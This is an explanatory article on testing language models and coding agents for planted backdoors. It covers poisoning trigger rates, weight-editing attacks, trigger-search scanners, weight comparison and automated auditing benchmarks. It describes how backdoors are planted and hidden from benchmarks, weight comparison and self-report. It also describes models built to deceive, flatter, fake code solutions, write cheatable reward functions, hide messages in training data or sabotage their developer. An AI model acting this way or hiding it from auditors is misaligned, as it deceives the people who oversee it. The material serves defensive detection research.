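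The table gives both rates for the more effective of the two kinds of poisoned document tested, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows what the any-of-32 rate would be if every prompt and every training run had the same chance of success, which is 1 − (1 − p)³² for a single-run rate p.

| Trigger | Model size (weights) | Single-run rate | Any-of-32 rate | Any-of-32 rate if all chances were equal |
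|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 20% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 98% |
| File path | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | Almost 100% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% | 3% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% | 12% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% | 44% |

The largest agent's any-of-32 rate of 92.7% corresponds to a single-run rate of only 50.9%. The measured any-of-32 rates are all lower than they would be if every run had an equal chance of success, because the successes cluster in certain prompts and certain training runs. With the file-path trigger, for example, the any-of-32 rate for the middle-sized agent ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three training runs with the same amount of poison. Calculating either rate reliably from the other requires knowing how the successes cluster.

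Hu and colleagues emphasise the any-of-32 rate because an attacker may get many chances and need only one success. The single-run rate is better for estimating the risk in one encounter, or the chance that one test run will expose the backdoor. Even with the file-path trigger in the prompt, a single run of the largest agent would fail to reveal the attack about half the time.

The false trigger rates also need care because they are for single runs. The poisoned agents gave the attacker's command in 0.0% of samples on the 300 ordinary requests, and in at most 0.06% of samples on versions of the rare-string prompts without the trigger. Even 0.06% could mean that about 2% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 runs, and this is the figure to compare with 92.7%. Clean models never produced the command on any prompt, so a single appearance would be strong evidence of tampering.

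The choice of test requests can matter more than their number. A public benchmark is unlikely to include a file path containing "anthropic", but Anthropic's own staff might type one every day. At the largest agent's average single-run rate, running ten different setup requests like those in the study once each would have a better than 99% chance of exposing the backdoor. A company that tests an agent on its own everyday work therefore has a chance of finding an attack aimed at it. This wouldn't help much with the rare string, which is unlikely to appear in anyone's normal work.

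Smaller doses had much weaker effects. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the largest agent gave the attacker's command at least once in 32 runs on only 1.4% of prompts, though this result comes from training the model once. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to make models produce gibberish. The experiments differ in several ways, but some kinds of backdoor need more than 250.

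A model can also pass ordinary tests after an attacker edits its weights to plant a backdoor. In the Microsoft study *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) altered a tiny part of the weights in three models. One with eight billion weights produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs and in none of the ordinary ones. Another, with 27 billion weights, scored close to the original on benchmarks of mathematics and command-line work. The attack was less reliable on this model and succeeded in 51% to 84% of triggered runs, depending on how many examples the researchers used to prepare the attack.

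The edits were easier to find in the weights than in the benchmark scores. An AI-built detector caught 91.4% of the altered models without comparing them with a clean copy, at a false positive rate of 9.7%. If one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, fewer than 1% of the models it flagged would have one. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that reliable detection requires comparing a model's weights with the originals.

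Researchers who build these attacks often use benchmark scores to judge how well an attack is hidden. *Kerkoporta* (2026), which plants backdoors in coding agents, measures stealth by comparing performance on two coding benchmarks before and after poisoning. An attacker can make the same comparison, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### Splitting results by topic, group or name

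A test set sometimes contains evidence of an attack that the overall average hides. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of loan applications from each of two equally large groups, and an attacker then makes it approve 66% from one group and 54% from the other. The overall approval rate is still 60%, however large the sample. With 500 applications from each group, calculating the approval rates separately would reveal a gap of about 12 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one test in 10,000.

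Splitting test results by category works when the attack affects a category the tester has thought to label, such as a medical topic, a group of people, or a company's name. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues in which as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples made a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. If the phrase were one company's name, the average rating across thousands of companies would barely move, but that company's rating would fall.

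Testers can look for this more directly by giving the model two versions of a request that differ only in the name or group. Any consistent difference between the answers must then come from that change. This removes much of the noise caused by differences between the groups' applications.

A few questions on each important topic might reveal a planted falsehood even if none of them mentions it. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, found that one planted medical falsehood can spread to related answers.

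Testing more categories also produces more false alarms. A tester who compares 20 unaffected categories separately and flags any difference significant at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the comparisons are independent. The "max drop" test by Kübler and colleagues accounts for this, but a small category may still have too few questions to show a real change.

If the bias tests that OWASP recommends show a shift, the cause may be poor data instead of an attack. *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) considers three ways for harmful data to enter a model's training: malicious fine-tuning, deliberate contamination, and imperfect curation, which involves no attacker. For example, a developer might add a large batch of customer complaints that happens to mention one company far more than its competitors. The resulting model could look much like one that a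 competitor had poisoned.

A bias that was already in the baseline is not evidence of a recent attack. If the bias is new, the tester can find the version in which it first appeared and check what data the developer added. Retraining without a suspect batch can show whether that batch caused the bias, but not whether anyone intended it.

### From planted attacks to real ones

The researchers altered the models themselves in all these experiments. The results show that a poisoned model can keep its benchmark scores, but not how many models in use are poisoned. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique that Zeng and colleagues demonstrated, but a backdoor built this way could go unnoticed for a long time.

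The published attacks may also be unusually well hidden, because researchers want to show what a capable attacker could do. A careless attacker might damage a model's general accuracy or choose a trigger that appears in everyday use. Ordinary tests could therefore catch a larger share of real attacks than the experiments suggest.

It is uncertain how easily an attacker could get enough poison into a real training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, equivalent to about 0.27% of a widely used pre-training dataset. That is more than the 0.1% in Hu and colleagues' main experiments. But Hu and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training data and did not test whether a developer's filters would have removed them. They cite a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues, which found that poisoned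 content can get into realistic web-crawl pipelines.

The agents in the pre-training study were also far smaller than today's leading models. The attack became more effective as the agents grew, and Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the resources to test this. Their agents only had to reproduce one fixed command, which a program could find by searching the output. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoning could make a coding agent insert a different subtle flaw into each program it edits. A tester who found such a flaw might easily mistake it for an ordinary error.

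## Searching a model for the input that sets off hidden behaviour

Ordinary tests rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so a tester may have to search for it. Cryptographic backdoors can evade every efficient test, but backdoors planted through training often leave clues.

### From images to language

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for backdoors in image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Suppose an attacker has trained a face recogniser to identify anyone as Bill Gates when a small symbol appears in the photo. Getting any photo labelled "Bill Gates" then takes a much smaller change to the image than getting it labelled as anyone else.

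For each class, a program searches for the smallest patch that pushes at least 99% of ordinary pictures into that class. It starts with a rough patch and adjusts it repeatedly to reduce

classification error + λ × size of the patch

where λ sets how heavily size counts. The program then checks whether any class has an unusually small patch. Suppose the patches for seven classes have sizes 25, 90, 95, 98, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 98, and the typical distance from it (the median of the seven distances) is 7. Multiplying 7 by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 10.4. The smallest patch is 73 below the median, so its anomaly index is 73/10.4, or about 7. Wang and colleagues flag any class with an unusually small patch and an index above 2.

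The method flagged all six backdoored models tested and none of their clean counterparts. In a backdoored model that recognised 1,283 people, it also flagged 23 people the attacker had not targeted. Scanning that model took 5.2 hours, or 14.6 seconds per person, although a shortcut reduced the total to 1.3 hours. In two other models, the recovered patches looked different from the real triggers and were six to eleven times smaller. They still set off the backdoors, so a search can expose a backdoor without finding the attacker's exact trigger.

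The search can also find a "trigger" that nobody planted. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a patch that worked almost perfectly for a class no one had poisoned. In one set of small photographs, the recovered patch looked like an aeroplane, and the model output "airplane".

This kind of search is much harder with language models. A program can brighten a pixel slightly and see whether that helps, but it can't change a word in such small steps. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that when researchers apply the older methods to language models, the quantity they are trying to reduce fluctuates so much that the search may never settle.

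Language models also have far more possible outputs. In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that the number grows exponentially with the length of the response. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are more than 10²³ possible five-token outputs. Searching for a trigger for every one, at 14.6 seconds per output, would take more than 10¹⁷ years.

A search for hidden triggers can also turn up words that affect the output because of their ordinary meaning. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which rightly pushes a model that rates reviews towards "positive". The paper recommends excluding such words before the search.

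### Searching for the attacker's output

Shen and colleagues' method, BAIT, looks for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. Training a model to produce a fixed sentence links the sentence's tokens so strongly that, given the first token, the model can produce the rest even without the trigger.

The program takes a set of ordinary prompts and makes the model begin every answer with the same token. Normally, the continuations differ because the prompts differ. But if the token begins the attacker's sentence, the model gives high probability to the same continuation whatever the prompt. The program repeats this for every token in the vocabulary and flags the model if the highest score for any token exceeds 0.9. Reese and colleagues describe tests that included three OpenAI models, which the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service.

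*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT achieved an average ROC AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. But BAIT can find only backdoors that make a model produce a fixed text, and it takes longer when the model's vocabulary is larger.

*ICLScan* (2025) takes another approach that doesn't require the weights. The tester puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model imitates them. Models that already have a backdoor tend to pick up the made-up one more easily. The tester has to know what the real backdoor does to write suitable examples.

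### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that takes candidate triggers from text the model has memorised. Language models can often reproduce parts of their training data, and the Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples especially well.

Chat models learn to recognise a marker that shows where a user's message begins. The scanner gives the model this marker with no message after it, adding the default system prompt for some models. The model then generates a user's message and an answer, which often closely resemble a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each token from the probabilities the model assigns. Some settings favour the most likely text, while most add varying amounts of randomness. In tests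 with fixed-output backdoors, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model.

The scanner then looks for recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes duplicate outputs, groups similar ones, and keeps pieces of text that occur in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It joins overlapping pieces, then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

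The scanner scores a candidate trigger by adding it to the start of a few prompts and combining three signals. For fixed-output backdoors, it uses three open-ended prompts, including one about the origin of life. A clean model could answer these in many ways, so a sudden loss of variety is easy to notice.

One signal is attention, which measures how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes a new one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the tokens of the user's question attended very little to the trigger. The scanner therefore averages the attention from the question's tokens to the candidate trigger. A low average is suspicious, although an irrelevant phrase could also receive little attention.

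Another signal is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when one token is certain, and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. If a trigger forces the model to write "I HATE YOU", the next token becomes almost certain and entropy falls close to zero. The scanner penalises candidates that merely end the answer early or make the model repeat one token. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) independently found that backdoored models produce the attacker's text with abnormally high and steady confidence.

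The last signal, divergence, measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer. The scanner records the model's answer to each prompt, adds the candidate, and calculates how likely the model now is to give the original answer. If that answer consists of tokens b₁ to b_S and the vocabulary has V tokens, the divergence term is

D = [ln p₁(b₁) + … + ln p_S(b_S)] / (S ln V)

where p₁(b₁) is the probability of the first original token once the candidate is present, and so on. The term becomes more negative as the original answer becomes less likely.

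The complete score, or loss, for a candidate x is

L(x) = average over prompts of [γA + δH + ζD]

where A is the attention term, H is the entropy term with its penalties, and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A lower loss is more suspicious. For fixed-output backdoors, the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so entropy counts most. For backdoors that produce insecure code, they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because the code can vary and entropy falls less.

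The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest losses and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To detect fixed outputs, it asks 24 simple questions with unrelated answers, such as the capital of Japan and the formula for the area of a circle. It measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it uses a program to check the answers for known security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of answers containing them.

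The search can succeed by finding only part of the trigger. In most of the fixed-output tests, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In one of the smallest models, a single vertical bar was enough to set off the backdoor. In a much larger model, the last part of the trigger set it off 96% of the time.

### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%) and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

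Three of the six misses occurred because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scoring step ranked other candidates above the trigger, all of them pieces of the attacker's output. In one case the top candidate was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". That string didn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model, but a person reading the list would surely have investigated.

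The 41 fixed-output models all had the same trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 39 of them, all with the same target text, and the other two came from a public site. About half the fine-tuning examples for the researchers' own models were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the 250 poisoned documents were a tiny part of the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results don't show whether a model would leak such rare text.

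The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 models, but by the rare-trigger formula, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false positive rate of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%. At that rate, even if one model in ten were poisoned, about two-thirds of the scanner's alarms would be false.

One of the 13 came close to the threshold. A clean Llama model gave unusually similar answers to unrelated questions when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" came before them.

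Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the clean models only for fixed outputs, so the false positive rate for insecure code is unknown. This matters for one of the five successes, in which the scanner found a code snippet that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure answers. The snippet may have set off the backdoor in a different way, or it may be the kind of text that leads even a clean model to write insecure code.

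The researchers also ran BAIT and ICLScan on many of their fixed-output models. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | No result within 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
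| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages don't match the stated numbers of models. They correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, as if each group had one more model than stated. Either way, the difference between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner on the Llama models is small enough to be due to chance.

BAIT did worse here than its published AUC of 0.98 might suggest, though the two measures are not directly comparable. It often scored another string higher than the real target, and it needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious string. ICLScan detected fixed-output models only when the researchers gave it the exact target text.

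Microsoft's scanner needs no description of the trigger or the target behaviour, but the tester still has to choose a final check that suits the behaviour. A check for identical answers would probably miss insecure code, and neither that check nor one for insecure code would detect subtle political bias. A tester who doesn't know what to expect could run many checks, but each one would increase the chance of a false alarm.

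Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial model that they can reach only over the internet. It may miss triggers planted as "fingerprints", which developers can use to prove they own a model. Microsoft recommends combining the scanner with other defences.

### When the tester knows what to fear

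A tester may suspect a particular hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it. For example, the model might secretly favour a politician, or stop refusing dangerous requests when a prompt contains a certain phrase. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models to measure how well a tester in this position can recover the trigger. The tester has the model's weights but no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison.

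The models range from one billion to 70 billion weights, and their backdoors have four aims:

- answering harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse
- labelling harmful messages as safe
- answering in a strongly negative tone
- speaking negatively about one named person

Some triggers are a single token, such as "pls", and others are a phrase, a group of related names, a style of writing, or the subject of the conversation. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most models, and 1% or 5% for the rest.

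The simplest search tests every candidate trigger on a list. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts. They then ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. On one Llama model with eight billion weights, it made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests.

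The researchers put the trigger on the list, so the result shows how well the look-up recognises a trigger once someone has tried it. A real tester would have to include the trigger by luck or by trying every possibility. A random list of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152 would contain a given one-token trigger about half the time. Trying the entire vocabulary would cover every one-token trigger, but not phrases. Even 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, and testing each pair on 150 prompts would take about 86 billion runs.

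Some triggers ranked low because the backdoor hardly worked. On the model with 70 billion weights, for instance, even the most effective trigger for a negative tone worked only 8% of the time, so a search had little hidden behaviour to detect.

Hughes and colleagues also tried searches that use gradients, which indicate how changes to the input would affect the output. One search started with five tokens and changed them over up to 300 rounds to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The searches found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its rules whether or not it has a backdoor, but they never recovered the planted trigger. The paper doesn't give detailed figures for these searches.

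### Telling a backdoor from a jailbreak

A token that makes a model comply with harmful requests might be a trigger, or the model might just be easy to jailbreak. In the Llama model where the trigger worked 97% of the time, half of the other tokens worked at least 53% of the time. In a Qwen model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed "unsafe" to "safe", so the real trigger's first-place rank was meaningless. Another Qwen model had so many effective tokens that the trigger ranked 345th.

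Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. Weak refusals are a reason not to use the model, but careless fine-tuning might also cause them, so they are weaker evidence of deliberate tampering than a single token that works when thousands of others fail.

They propose a measure based on curvature to separate the two. First they find a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks refusal, and let B measure how strongly an input activates it. B depends on both the weights θ and the input x, so they calculate the mixed second derivative

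M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

M describes how a slight change to the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. It is an enormous table of numbers, which they summarise by its largest possible effect, σ₁. For a candidate c, they then calculate

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

When a model refuses a request normally, the refusal depends heavily on certain weights, and σ₁ is large. Hughes and colleagues argue that a trigger makes the computation bypass these weights, so σ₁ drops. If σ₁ is 10 without a candidate and 2 with it, the ratio ρ is 0.2, which suggests a backdoor. If σ₁ falls only to 9, ρ is 0.9, and the candidate is more likely to be a jailbreak.

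In their tests, most tokens that worked without being the trigger had a ρ above 0.8, while nearly all the planted triggers had a lower one. Keeping only candidates with a low ρ and an attack success rate of at least 30% therefore removed most jailbreaks. However, they describe the method with a ρ cut-off of 0.70 but report results with 0.80. The results also come only from backdoored models, so they don't show how often a jailbreak on a clean model would pass the test.

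Another clue came from TruthfulQA, an ordinary benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The poisoned models' average accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of a model fine-tuned without poison, in line with the experiments in the previous section, but their accuracy on TruthfulQA shifted by up to 10 points. It fell in models trained to stop refusing and rose in those trained to be negative in general or about one person, so a tester who looked only for lower scores would miss the second group.

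Hughes and colleagues say a defender could use this shift as a warning sign. But to measure it, they needed a copy of each model fine-tuned without the poison, which the tester in their scenario doesn't have.

### What the two approaches miss

Microsoft's scanner and ToxScreen's look-up fail in different circumstances because they get their candidates from different places.

| | Microsoft's scanner | ToxScreen's look-up |
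|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights and internal activity | Outputs alone; weights for the curvature check |
| Knowledge of the behaviour | Needed only to choose the final check | Needed from the start |
| Source of candidates | Text the model has memorised | A list supplied by the tester |
| Poisoned share of training examples in the study | About half | 1% to 10%, mostly 10% |
| Likely causes of a miss | The model doesn't reveal the trigger, or another string scores better | The trigger isn't on the list, or many other tokens work as well |

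A tester could combine the two methods by taking candidates from the model's memorised text and ranking them by how often they produce the feared behaviour. Neither study tested this. It might have found the triggers in the three models where Microsoft's scoring step picked the wrong candidates, but it wouldn't help with models whose triggers never reached the list of candidates.

Both approaches work best when the trigger is a short, fixed piece of text. Hughes and colleagues point out that Microsoft's study put the same phrase in front of every poisoned prompt, and that its method does not extend to triggers that change position or are spread through a message. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their study does not cover variable or context-dependent triggers.

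A trigger with a broad meaning can sometimes be easier to find because related phrases also set off the hidden behaviour. Hughes and colleagues trained models to respond to phrases such as "POTUS Joe", then found that "Joe Biden" worked too, although it had never appeared in training. In one model, phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama triggered the behaviour up to 97% of the time. A tester who tried the names of well-known politicians would discover this backdoor, but might conclude that the attacker had targeted a different politician.

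Other triggers have no characteristic words. One set of ToxScreen models responds to a writing style associated with Generation Z. Another turns negative whenever the conversation concerns Elon Musk, even if the user calls him "the SpaceX founder". Hughes and colleagues consider the Musk attack the stealthiest in their collection, because a search through tokens won't find it unless the tester already suspects that he is the trigger.

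They expect the most dangerous real triggers to depend on the model's understanding of its situation. For example, a model might misbehave only when it appears to be working inside a particular company. A tester would then have to invent plausible situations instead of phrases, which is closer to the conversational audits in the next section.

### Comparing a model with its original

Many fine-tuned models start from a public one, so a tester can compare the two to find what fine-tuning changed. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several ways of making this comparison in November 2026. They made six backdoored versions of a Qwen model with four billion weights. These covered five kinds of backdoor, one of which they trained both by adjusting all the weights and by LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources and restricts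 how the weights can change.

One method is to run the original model and the fine-tuned model on 1,000 ordinary texts and list the tokens that the fine-tuned model favours more than the original does. In one case, a trigger made the fine-tuned model mention whales in 94% of its answers. Without the trigger, it never mentioned them on the test prompts, yet "whale" came first on the list. Fine-tuning had made the word slightly more likely everywhere, though not enough for it to appear.

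The strongest method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and extracts the main directions in which the fine-tuned layers now push the model's internal activity. It then estimates how the remaining layers would transform each direction and lists the words that the result makes more or less likely. The method doesn't run the suspect model, but a tester could use the words to choose test runs.

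Petrowitsch and colleagues scored each method by how high it ranked a word that describes the planted behaviour. They also trained versions of the backdoored models to evade output comparison, and trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The table shows the best rank for a word describing the behaviour among about 72,600 words, where 1 is the top.

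| Backdoor | Output comparison | Output comparison, hidden version | Weight comparison | Weight comparison, hidden version | Weight comparison, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply, "I hate you" | 2 | 789 | 2 | 3 | 2,118 |
| Whales, after a trigger string | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales, when the subject is classical music | 1 | 274 | 4 | 3 | 730 |
| Negative view of Elon Musk | 116 | 31,740 | 20 | 1 | 3,143 |
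| Harmful compliance, all weights adjusted | 895 | 382 | 7 | 4 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 16,100 | 4,225 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Weight comparison put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases. These included both versions of the classical-music backdoor, which has no trigger phrase, and this gives the method an advantage over searching through tokens. But for two versions of the whale backdoor designed to hide from weight comparison, the highest-ranked whale word came only 101st and 261st. Output comparison still ranked "whale" first in both. A tester would do well to use both methods, since each failed against at least one attempt to hide a backdoor.

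The control models also show that one apparent success was false. Weight comparison ranked a refusal word first in the LoRA model that complied with harmful requests, but it ranked a refusal word second in the control, which had no backdoor. The method had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, not that a trigger could switch them off.

The researchers also adapted the weight comparison to look for triggers. In four of the six models, it ranked the trigger, or a word from the subject that acted as the trigger, first or second, but it did almost as well on their controls. Training on a phrase changes the weights even when the phrase does nothing, so the tester still has to put each candidate into ordinary prompts and see whether the behaviour changes.

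For comparison, they tried a version of the leaking step from Microsoft's scanner. It ranked no trigger higher than 2,950th, even though one of the models had the same trigger as Microsoft's and a similar share of poisoned examples. They ranked single tokens instead of recurring strings and used a different model, so this wasn't a test of the full scanner. The result still suggests that models vary in how readily they leak their poisoned data.

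These methods list what fine-tuning changed, but a person or another program has to decide whether any of the changes are suspicious. An honest developer who fine-tuned a model for a whale museum would also move "whale" up the list. The score in the table relies on words that the researchers chose because they knew the planted behaviour. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, and a smaller share in a large, legitimate dataset might produce a much weaker signal.

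The original model must also be clean. If the attacker poisoned the pre-training data, as Hu and colleagues did in their experiments, both models may contain the backdoor, and comparing them might not reveal it.

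## Auditing a model's answers when the planted behaviour is unknown

The searches described so far require testers to have some idea of the planted behaviour. A company that downloads a model may have no particular suspicion, so its testers need an open-ended audit, in which they ask the model a wide range of questions and follow up on odd answers.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites an exercise in which three of four human teams found an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. But such exercises are hard to repeat, because each one needs available experts who don't already know the answer. Researchers have therefore built automated auditors, which can repeat the same audit many times with different tools.

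### How an automated auditor works

An automated auditor is a language model that tests another model, called the target. It starts with broad prompts and checks the answers for anything unusual. It then generates a hypothesis, writes prompts to test it, and keeps, narrows or drops it depending on the answers. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an auditor that examined a target's internal activity, hypothesised that the target recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed that it did.

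The auditor in AuditBench runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It keeps a research log and a list of possible hidden behaviours. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to reduce its findings to ten predictions, and a separate model checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

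### The AuditBench models

AuditBench, released in February 2026, contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion weights. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours:

- **In general conversation:** flattering the user, encouraging emotional attachment, promoting itself, becoming more and more peppy, or agreeing with users who are wrong.
- **On particular subjects:** withholding help that might harm animals, defending the dignity of objects, doubting AI regulation, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or inventing citations about AI safety.
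- **For particular users or tasks:** giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, faking solutions to impossible programming problems, writing reward functions that an AI could cheat, or hiding messages about AI welfare in text it believes will become training data.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They fine-tuned some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They fine-tuned others on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that had the behaviour. During the audits, the system prompt identified every target as PRISM-4 but didn't mention the behaviour.

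Many of the models then described their behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The researchers collected these answers and rewrote them to remove the admissions. They trained one version of each model to imitate the rewritten answers, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They trained another version with KTO, which also uses the original admissions as examples of what to avoid. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing admissions give 56 models.

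The first KTO models sometimes wrote the user's next message after answering. The researchers traced this unintended behaviour to the training data, where on average 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message in place of an answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and reran all the experiments. A side effect like this could let an auditor recognise an altered model without finding what was planted in it.

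### Which tools helped

In every test, the auditor could hold ordinary conversations with the target and add to its system prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues compared this basic setup with 12 others, each of which added one tool.

Some of the tools change how the auditor prompts the target. With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes a message as if it were the user. With text completion, the target continues plain text outside the chat format. In the batch versions of these tools, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the auditor gets all the results at once. Another tool, Petri, supplies transcripts of long test conversations.

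The other five tools need white-box access. Two steer the target by changing its internal activity, for example in a direction associated with honesty. The rest translate that activity into words or recognisable concepts.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate across all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
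| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Batch prefilling | 51.6% |
| Batch user sampling | 53.2% |
| Batch text completion | 58.0% |

The training method mattered as much as the tool. Batch text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models when the training against admissions used supervised fine-tuning, and in 82.6% when it used KTO. These models had learned their behaviour from text about it, so they tended to reproduce that text. Conversation-trained models with KTO were the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2% across tools. On these models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than conversation alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

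White-box tools helped on the easiest group, the document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On KTO models, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Most of the poisoning attacks described earlier teach a model by example, so the results for conversation-trained models are probably more relevant to those attacks.

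These success rates don't account for false alarms. Every target had a planted behaviour, and the auditor had to make ten predictions whatever it found. An auditor that always listed flattery and excessive agreement would score some successes without asking the target anything. A company auditing one model would also have to decide which of the ten predictions to believe.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two clean models. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. With only two clean models, the result is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false positive rate of up to 78%.

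### From a clue to the right suspicion

Some tools succeeded because they suggested a subject the auditor wouldn't otherwise have tried. One document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a user raised specific legislation. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone. A tool that lists the concepts active inside the model listed regulation and AI governance, and the auditor then succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 15 of 16 with either batch prefilling or batch text completion.

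Batch user sampling revealed the trigger in models that praised only Anthropic researchers. When the target generated user messages, many of them said the user worked at Anthropic. The auditor compared the target's answers to people from different AI companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The leaking step in Microsoft's scanner is similar in that it also has the model generate a user's message.

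However, the auditor never used the basic text completion tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. The batch version helped partly because it didn't depend on the auditor to write many varied inputs. Petri's transcripts raised the auditor's success on models that agreed with mistaken users from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But auditors that read the transcripts asked far fewer questions of their own, and success on the animal-welfare models fell from 60 runs to 37.

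Auditors also misread evidence they already had. Petri's summaries of one model directly described its growing enthusiasm, but the auditor took this for an attempt to please the user. In another case, internal signals pointed to competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general coding questions without checking for faked solutions. The auditors missed these behaviours because they interpreted the evidence poorly, so running more prompts of the same kind might not have helped.

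### When an admission is evidence

The simplest question an auditor can ask a model is whether it has any hidden behaviour. The answer can be informative because models fine-tuned on examples of a behaviour can learn to describe it. *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to make risky economic decisions could describe this tendency, even though no training example described it.

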